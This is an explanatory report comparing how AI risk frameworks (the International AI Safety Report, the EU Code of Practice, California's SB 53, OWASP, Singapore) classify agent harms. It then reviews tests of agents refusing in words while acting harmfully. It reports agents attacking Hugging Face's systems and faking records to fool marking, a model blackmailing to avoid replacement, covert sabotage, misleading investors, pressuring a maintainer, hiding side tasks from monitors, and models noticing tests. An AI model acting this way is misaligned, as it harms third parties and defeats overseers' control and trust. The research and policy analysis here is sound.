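If an agent misreads an instruction and deletes a small firm's customer records, the loss falls far below every threshold in the developers' safety policies. Whether a government or standards body counts it depends on how that body classifies harms. Some classify them by cause and others by how severe the outcome could be. California looks at what the model itself did, while Singapore's government and many security specialists look for weak points in systems that organisations already use.

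### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories: malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm; malfunctions, in which the AI fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way; and systemic risks, such as job losses, which come from the widespread use of AI across society. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, but it is not binding and recommends no policies.

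An intrusion that nobody asked for, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, is a malfunction in this scheme. Bengio and colleagues divide malfunctions into reliability challenges and loss of control, and reserve "loss of control" for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It is less clear which kind the Hugging Face attack was. It may not count as loss of control, because Hugging Face shut the agents out on the third day.

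The remaining category is reliability, meaning how far a system does what its developer or user intended. Its examples are invented facts, basic reasoning errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs, tool failures, and poor coordination between agents. None of these describes agents that recognise an attack as out of bounds and join it anyway. Poor coordination doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face either, because those agents coordinated well. The report's evidence dates from before December 2025, so it couldn't have covered the incidents of summer 2026.

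The report discusses misaligned behaviour mainly as something that could lead to loss of control later. For that to happen, an AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to do so, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. Access therefore affects how likely the harm is, although it isn't a separate category in the report.

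Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". Hijacking falls between two of them, because an outsider means harm and the agent malfunctions. They discuss it in a box within the reliability section, and discuss AI systems as targets again under cyberattacks. Persuasion is spread across even more categories. A propagandist's use of AI is malicious, but a companion app can make its users dependent without anyone intending it, and the systemic category includes damage to people's ability to make their own choices.

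### The EU's four specified risks

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The European AI Office published the final version of the Code on 10 July 2025, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the Act's duties apply either way.

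The Code uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from the most advanced models, which is different from its meaning in the International AI Safety Report. The Code's safety chapter, which is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, specifies four such risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging;
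- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, in which a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, defined as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

To qualify, manipulation must target large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. A model that slanted its advice to a defence minister could qualify, but a scammer who used a model to deceive a single pensioner would not. The drafters were particularly concerned about long conversations in which people don't realise they are being influenced. The eight-week experiment with a covertly political chatbot closely resembled this, though the chatbot had little effect.

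The EU lists manipulation alongside hacking, a position closer to Google's than to OpenAI's. Signatories must assess manipulation for every model the chapter covers, even if they think the danger is small.

The definition of cyber offence mostly covers help for attackers. An attack that AI agents started on their own would fit better under loss of control, which the drafters say can arise from misalignment.

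The Code treats tools as a source of risk, not as a risk in themselves. It lists the ability to use tools among a model's capabilities, and access to tools among the circumstances that affect what the model can do. If additional tools seriously undermine a developer's case that a model is safe, the developer must update its report to the AI Office. Connecting an unchanged model to more software may therefore require a new assessment.

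CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess these four risks and also look for others. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and economic security, so mass surveillance and payment theft could in principle qualify. None of the three leading developers has a threshold for either. But a risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

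The Code's rules on serious incidents cover much smaller harms. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Because the reporting duty also covers models still in development, the Hugging Face attack would probably count as a serious breach.

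### Conduct and damage in California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two parts. The first requires a risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

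The second part is about what the model does. It must do at least one of three things:

- help someone create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by "providing expert-level assistance";
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, by "engaging in conduct with no meaningful human oversight";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

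The definition covers a model that gives expert help with weapons, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses an agent to do $2 billion of damage to a chain of hospitals. The definition would cover the attack if the gang started the agent and left it unsupervised, but not if gang members directed every step, even though the hospitals would lose the same amount.

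There is a reasonable case for limiting the definition to attacks that nobody is supervising, since these are the new problem and criminal law already applies to people who direct an attack. But the definition leaves out attacks in which humans stay closely involved, however large, and these include many of the most serious break-ins so far.

The definition covers some persuasion because theft includes "theft by false pretense". An unsupervised agent that tricked people out of their money could therefore meet the conduct test. Political propaganda could not meet it, even if it changed the result of an election.

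The damage threshold excludes almost everything that agents are known to have done. A theft of 5 crore rupees, similar in size to some of the recent Indian cases, is about $500,000. Passing the $1 billion threshold would take more than 2,000 thefts of that size, all in one incident.

The state has a separate test for what developers must report. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

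At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He was speaking 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report. His assessment seems right for the three kinds of incident that involve harm. The fourth is more debatable, because some of the agents put false entries in their records, though apparently to fool automated marking and not OpenAI's staff. An attack on another company's live systems can therefore be reportable under the EU's Code but not under California's law.

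SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. These large developers can still choose their own thresholds, but they may now break the law if they ignore them.

Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release. That may change, because in September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory outside checks, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. On 18 November, his office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The federal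 government, which has a task force that targets state AI laws, may oppose any new rules.

SB 53 also requires an annual review of some of its definitions, starting by January 2027. The review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not what counts as catastrophic.

### Weak points in deployed agents

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 after consulting more than 100 specialists (OWASP, 2025). The list is a practical one for people who build and defend agents, and it describes ways in which an agent can go wrong. In "agent goal hijack", hidden instructions redirect the agent. In "tool misuse", the agent uses legitimate tools destructively. In "identity and privilege abuse", credentials let the agent do more than its owner intended.

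One entry, "human-agent trust exploitation", is about persuasion. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, describes it in its *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* as the use of deception, emotional manipulation or false explanations to make people approve something harmful. A company that relies on human approval to control its agents is exposed to this, since an agent that can't delete a database on its own may still be able to get a person to approve the deletion by presenting it as routine.

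Most of the risks on the list involve an attacker. Palo Alto Networks' summary describes even "rogue agents" as compromised or malicious. OpenAI's agents did some of what the summary describes, such as colluding and departing from their intended goals, but "malicious" doesn't fit them well because they were trying to get a better score.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI gives more attention to ordinary errors. The harms it lists are erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before using it, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), the 20 May update added advice on teams of agents, agents supplied by other companies, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

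Both documents are voluntary. The Singaporean government's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the framework as guidance, and the law firm CMS calls it a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

### The deleted customer records

The five texts treat the agent's misreading of "old customer records" very differently.

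| Text | Does the deletion count? | Date | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Yes, as a reliability failure | February 2026 | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Not as a systemic risk, but possibly as a serious incident if the harm to property is serious enough | July 2025 | Companies that choose to sign, though the AI Act's duties are compulsory |
| California's SB 53 | No | September 2025 | Developers of the largest models |
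| OWASP's agentic list | Probably, as tool misuse | December 2025 | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework | Yes, as an erroneous action | Updated May 2026 | Nobody |

Only the voluntary guides clearly cover the deletion. This is less alarming than it looks, because the EU and California wrote their rules for extreme risks, and a small firm can still use ordinary contract law against a supplier. Those rules also apply to the model's developer, whereas the firm was responsible for letting the agent delete records without anyone's approval. The OWASP and Singapore guides are written for the people who make those decisions.

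An honest mistake like this one seems to fall outside SB 53's definition however large the loss, although California's legislators mentioned malfunctions among the dangers that led them to act. Suppose the records belonged to a large bank and losing them cost $2 billion. The loss could meet the damage threshold because the law counts intangible property. But the agent had permission to use the database, and it didn't help to make a weapon, steal anything or evade anyone's control. A lawyer might argue that the deletion was a "cyberattack", since the law doesn't define the term, but that would stretch the word's meaning.

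Under the EU's Code, the bank's loss would almost certainly be a serious incident. The developer would have to report it within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, though it might not find out for a while if the bank didn't tell it.

### What incident databases add

Incident databases start from events that have happened, so nobody has to decide in advance which risks are severe enough to include. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news reports, classifies an event as an incident if it caused harm and as a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. It includes the PocketOS deletion, although the loss was far below any legal threshold for a catastrophe.

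The monitor also groups events by what the AI was doing. Bengio and colleagues use its figures for "content generation" (which includes deepfakes), which show a large rise in monthly reports since 2021. They warn that such databases can't replace systematic measurement. Victims of fraud may be too embarrassed to come forward, for example. As with the tally of AI-assisted hacking, more reports don't necessarily mean more harm. Entries based on early news can also go out of date, as the one on PocketOS did.

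Even so, these records can affect what regulators learn. The EU's Code calls for signatories to check incident databases, police reports, news and social media for serious incidents involving their models, so a developer might find a case there that a customer never reported. California will publish an annual summary of critical safety incidents from January 2027, but it may contain very little if the attack on Hugging Face didn't qualify.

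### Separating the source from the harm

Researchers who build automated checks for agents have found that the categories in many of these lists overlap. *AgentDoG* (2026), a system that examines an agent's behaviour for signs of danger, needs categories that are distinct. The paper criticises earlier schemes for treating hidden instructions and unauthorised access as two risks of the same kind. Hidden instructions are a cause, and unauthorised access is what the agent does as a result, so a single incident can easily involve both.

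The categories in OWASP's list also overlap. An agent that reads a malicious email and then misuses a tool belongs under both "agent goal hijack" and "tool misuse". The overlap does little harm in a checklist for engineers, who should protect against both anyway, but it makes incidents hard to count.

AgentDoG therefore gives each case separate labels for the source of the risk, how the agent failed, and the harm that followed. With only a harm label, a reader of the customer records example couldn't tell which of the four possible sources was responsible. A source label alone wouldn't show that the same backup could help whichever source it was.

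Separate labels also keep a scheme short. For example, four sources of harm and six channels of action need only ten labels, while a single list of their combinations could need up to 24 entries. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the same three dimensions and adds more specific labels for new kinds of agent, so that researchers can still compare results across settings.

The source is usually the hardest label to assign, because it can depend on what the model understood at the time. When Anthropic changed its mind about its models' break-ins, the source label in a scheme like AgentDoG's would have changed too, but not the record of what the models did or whom they harmed.

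## How do assessors test whether a model will use a harmful channel?

Labels like AgentDoG's describe harm that has already happened. Before a model's release, assessors have to estimate harm that hasn't happened yet, and for that they need answers to four separate questions:

- Can the model carry out the harmful act?
- Will it try?
- Does it have the access it would need?
- Would a person or a safeguard stop it?

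In its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what they produce. It considers sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do such work with very little oversight, depending on the models' goals and how well people monitor them.

One test rarely answers all four questions. AISI's December network test measured ability, since the testers told the models to attack and no defenders tried to stop them. In SHADE-Arena, testers tell a model to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job. Opus 4.6 managed this 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning, which is evidence about whether someone would catch it. Neither test measures whether a model would do such things without instructions.

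### How a rare act becomes frequent

Suppose people run 10 million agent sessions a day with one model. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) In one session in ten, the agent has access to something it could seriously damage. It tries to do so in one in 100,000 of those sessions. Half of its attempts would work if nobody intervened, and safeguards miss one in five of those. Multiplying these together gives the expected number of harmful incidents:

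10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.00001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 per day

A person who ran ten sessions a day would see one attempt about every 270 years, on average, but the model still does harm somewhere every day.

| Change to the example | Harmful incidents |
|---|---|
| None | 1 a day |
| Safeguards miss 2% of the attempts that would work, not 20% | 1 every 10 days |
| One session in 1,000 has the access, not one in ten | 1 every 100 days |
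| The agent tries in one in 1,000 sessions with access, not one in 100,000 | 100 a day |

One very low factor can keep the total low even when the others are high. But the factors can also rise together. A model that gets better at hacking may also get better at avoiding detection, which could raise both its success rate and the share of attempts that safeguards miss.

Rare acts are hard to find by testing. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions, a thousand tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, and even 100,000 independent tests would miss it 37% of the time. The main automated audit of Opus 4.6 used about 100,000 queries, and Anthropic acknowledges that an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures.

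Testers improve their chances of seeing a model use a harmful channel by choosing situations likely to prompt this behavior, but they can't use the resulting rate directly in a calculation like the one above.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

One way to test whether a model will help with a harmful request is to make the request and see whether the model refuses. Most early safety tests did this with chatbots. In October 2024, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) put openly malicious requests to agents instead. Its 110 tasks cover 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and terrorism, and each task requires two to eight tools.

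Assessors give a model harmful tasks, such as ordering a forged passport by email, and harmless counterparts, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate. The harmless tasks help them tell a model that refuses from one that can't do the work. Software checks whether the model used the right tools with the right details, and a second language model judges only narrow points, such as whether an email makes the intended request. Leading models complied with many of the harmful tasks even when nobody tried to trick them.

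Kumar and colleagues reported a similar problem at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Agents that operate a web browser pursued harmful requests that the same models refused in chat. The study's best-known figure comes from requests that people had rewritten to get past refusals, so it doesn't measure how agents respond to unmodified requests.

Some studies compared a model's conversations with separate agent runs. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, instead looked for single runs in which a model refused in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. They gave six leading models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. In one run, a model said it had to follow data protection rules but also retrieved patient records and exported a document.

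All six models sometimes refused a request in words while making a forbidden tool call, even when instructed to check that each action was authorised. Cartagena and Teixeira counted 219 such cases in about 4,500 runs with that instruction, or roughly 5%. Among the runs in which a model refused in words, the share that also included a forbidden call ranged from 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. However, only two of the seven harmful scenarios in each field were plain requests. The other five used some form of manipulation, and the published totals combine both kinds.

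Claude's lead also shrinks when runs without tool calls are excluded. Without the added instruction, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of all runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude used no tools in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. An agent that rarely uses its tools is safer in this test, but it may also be less useful.

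*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about plain requests. The researchers gave eight open models the public AgentHarm tasks under several conditions, keeping the requests the same. In one condition, the model could only converse. In another, it could see the tools, but the researchers told it to reply in conversation. In a third, they told it to carry out the request.

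| Model | Refused in conversation | Refused with tools visible | Refused when told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

In all eight models, refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower in the action setting than in conversation. Rates were already lower when the tools were only visible. A system prompt that described the model as an agent but offered no tools made little difference.

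Refusal rates in chat were a poor guide to which model was safest with tools. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b refused almost equally often in chat, but when told to act, one refused 30% of the time and the other 79%. Part of the drop in refusals between chat and action might come from the grading, because software checked for tool calls while a language model judged the conversations. These are also fairly small open models, so the size of the drop may not carry over to the leading commercial ones.

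Two papers from October 2026 found that models can refuse a request in text and still act unsafely with tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that up to 66% of the requests a model refused in chat led to unsafe behaviour with tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), which used plain harmful requests and open models, 33.6% of the harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn.

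### Why refusals don't carry over

Cartagena and Teixeira suspect training is the cause. Developers have mostly taught models to refuse by rewarding good written answers, and choosing a tool may depend on partly separate processes inside the model. They couldn't test this because they observed only what the models did.

Rodríguez and colleagues examined the models' internal activity and found that a request's harmfulness was as detectable there with tools as without them, but that with tools the models needed a much stronger sign of harm before they refused. If that is right, training a model to detect more kinds of harm may not help much, since it already detects the harm and acts anyway.

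*Behavior Beyond Text* reports that the internal signal behind chat refusals was weaker during tool selection in four of the five models it tested. But restoring the signal reversed only a minority of the unsafe tool calls in four of the five models, so something else must also contribute to them.

In a small pilot, *Before Retrieval Begins* found that training on written refusals, with no tool calls in the training data, could sometimes reduce an agent's harmful tool calls while leaving its harmless behaviour intact. This result didn't hold for every model.

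Blocking an action doesn't necessarily make a model less willing to attempt it. When Cartagena and Teixeira used software to block forbidden calls, the models attempted them about as often as before, though the experiment could have missed a small change. Leaks of personal data into the models' answers still fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. The researchers were testing their own blocking software, but the result makes sense because the software can stop a call regardless of how willing the model is to attempt it.

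### Misuse on a computer screen

Models can become less likely to refuse harmful requests when they use tools, even if the tool is only a spreadsheet. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a small pilot in which one AI model tried to bring out bad behaviour in another that was operating a simulated computer. The pilot found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. In one case, Opus 4.6 worked on the accounts of an apparent criminal gang. Opus 4.5 gave similar results, so the weakness wasn't new.

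Anthropic says both models knowingly helped, "in small ways", with efforts towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes. It concludes that its usual safety training probably works less well when a model operates a computer through its screen. Axios headlined the finding *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), but Anthropic gave no rates for the pilot, so outsiders can't tell how common the behaviour was.

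The spreadsheets contained only words and numbers that a chatbot could also have written, and they could cause harm only if a person used them. The computer made the model more compliant but did not give it a new channel of action.

Later models may do better. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 matched or outperformed Opus 4.8 across a set of agent safety tests that included malicious use of computer-use agents, with the largest gains in resistance to hijacking. But this compares two agents, so it doesn't show whether the gap between an agent and a chatbot has closed.

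### When an assigned goal conflicts with avoiding harm

In all these tests, a user asks for something harmful. To study misaligned actions, assessors instead give a model an ordinary goal and arrange the situation so that only a harmful act will achieve it. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models in simulated companies sometimes blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced.

A blackmail rate alone doesn't explain why a model chose blackmail. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, November 2026) paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. The goals ranged from finishing a weekly report on time to preventing a hundred deaths. The harms covered six categories at three levels of severity each.

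| Category | Low | Intermediate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking information | An internal meeting schedule | Confidential documents | A company's AI model |
| Deception | A false notice of a minor outage | A false warning of a serious fault | A false evacuation order |
| Impersonation | A routine message in a colleague's name | An order in an executive's name | An order from a fake safety official to enter an unsafe building |
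| Sabotage | Ten minutes' disruption to a test service | A day's delay to a software release | An hour without hospital patient monitoring |
| Coercion | A threat to reveal an embarrassing mistake | A threat to reveal an affair | A threat to release records that could end a career |
| Withholding help | A ten-minute delay to non-urgent help | A serious injury | A death |

Jaipersaud and Creager tested one open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They first asked it to compare the goals with one another, and the harms with one another, which gave each goal an importance score *G* and each harm a severity score *H*. They then predicted how strongly the model would favour the harmful option in a conflict with a simple formula:

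preference for harm ≈ *a* + *bG* − *cH*

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the data. The model was more likely to choose the harmful act when the goal was more important, and less likely when the harm was more severe. Each effect was roughly the same size regardless of the level of the other factor. The formula explained over half of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Goals from well-known safety tests, such as "serve American interests", fell near the middle of the importance scale, so a test with a different goal could produce a quite different rate.

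The researchers next put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios and changed how the model had to respond.

| What the model had to do | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|
| Choose one of two options | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Make one tool call | 73.8% |
| Act over several steps, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Act over several steps, with only the facts stated | 25.4% |
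| Search a mailbox for the facts, then act | 2.8% |

The model chose the harmful action far more often when responding to a conflict with a single tool call than when answering the same conflict in writing. Among the responses in which it either chose or refused that action, the harmful share was 52% for written answers and 85% for tool calls. The increase didn't come from deciding more often, since the model reached a decision in 92% of written answers and 87% of tool calls.

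In the mailbox test, the model acted harmfully in 2.8% of runs, refused in only about 13%, and reached no decision in 84%. Among the runs with a decision, roughly one in six was harmful. The overall rate is low largely because the model usually didn't get as far as the conflict. A more capable model might get there more often, and this test can't show what it would choose.

In one version of the experiment, the model's actions did match its words. When it had to choose an option and then act on it, it took the harmful action about 98% of the time after choosing harm and about 3% of the time after choosing to refuse. An explicit choice just before the action may therefore predict what the model will do better than a refusal in an ordinary chat. All these results come from one model, and Jaipersaud and Creager don't claim that others would behave the same way.

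### What a simulation leaves out

Simulated tools let assessors study harmful acts without hurting anyone, but they also remove obstacles. The tools in *Mind the GAP* return all their data without a login, while a real hospital might require a password and would probably record the access. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe success on their tasks as only a proxy for harm, because their tools make the tasks easier than they would be in reality.

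Graders also have to decide what counts as harm. In *Mind the GAP*, an attempt counts as a violation even if software blocks it. The tool calls come before the final written answer, so a model that looked at forbidden data and then declined to reveal it gets the same mark as one that only pretended to refuse. The grader also flagged 3.8% of runs in which the request was legitimate. In one of these, DeepSeek needed to check one setting but retrieved the whole configuration. Jaipersaud and Creager have the opposite problem. They label a multi-step run by how it ends, so a harmful attempt followed by a refusal counts as a refusal.

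A model that suspects a test may behave differently from one that doesn't, and Anthropic calls this the biggest challenge for its assessments. In Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test. Models don't always mention their suspicions. AISI found that an early version of Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, but when shown two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time. In a brief trial by Apollo Research, the model said it suspected a test so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment.

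Anthropic tries to reduce the effect of test awareness by basing test scenarios on real work and suppressing the internal activity that seems to accompany suspicion. It thinks this awareness made Opus 4.6 look modestly better than it would in real use. A model can also behave worse in a test than in real use if it recognises a simulation and sees less reason to hold back, which may have happened in Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident.

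Benchmarks also become outdated quickly. Cartagena and Teixeira collected all their data over two days in February 2026, and OpenAI has since moved from GPT-5.2, which they tested, to GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer may also train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident, so that its score improves more than its behaviour does. *AgentHarm* keeps 30% of its tasks private to guard against this. But new tasks of the same kind won't reveal a failure that nobody has thought to test for.

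### The case for early warnings

The best defence of these tests is that they can be useful without predicting how often a failure will happen. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call their simulated cases "early warning signs", meaning specific failures that developers should study before they give agents more authority.

In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent at an AI company and objected to an experiment. In 11 of 20 runs it secretly interfered with the work while making it look legitimate. In another eight it interfered but told the team. Ten other models never interfered secretly in a total of 200 runs, though most sometimes interfered openly.

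Lynch and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models. They searched for scenarios that produced failures, and tuned this one mainly to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.5. The sample is also very small. By the method they use for their margins of error, a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether suspicion made it more or less likely to interfere.

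A single run can also mislead assessors. In one run of a fictional fraud case, GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a suspicious payment from investors by sending a misleading notice, but refused when he later asked it to falsify the minutes of a board meeting. In another run, it refused to send the notice. In a third, it sent the notice and then warned the investors without the founder's knowledge. An assessor who saw only one of these runs could have called the model complicit, careful or insubordinate.

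A warning is still useful if it leads to a remedy or resembles something that later happens. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. They also point to a real case in which a software maintainer rejected code from an agent running on OpenClaw, and the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The earlier simulations had given developers reason to take coercion by agents seriously, though they didn't predict that case.

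The absence of a warning in testing is much weaker evidence than a warning. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't reveal how far Mythos 5 would go, partly because they had never included a hacking exercise with conflicting signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. The company has since added one, but thinks other gaps probably remain.
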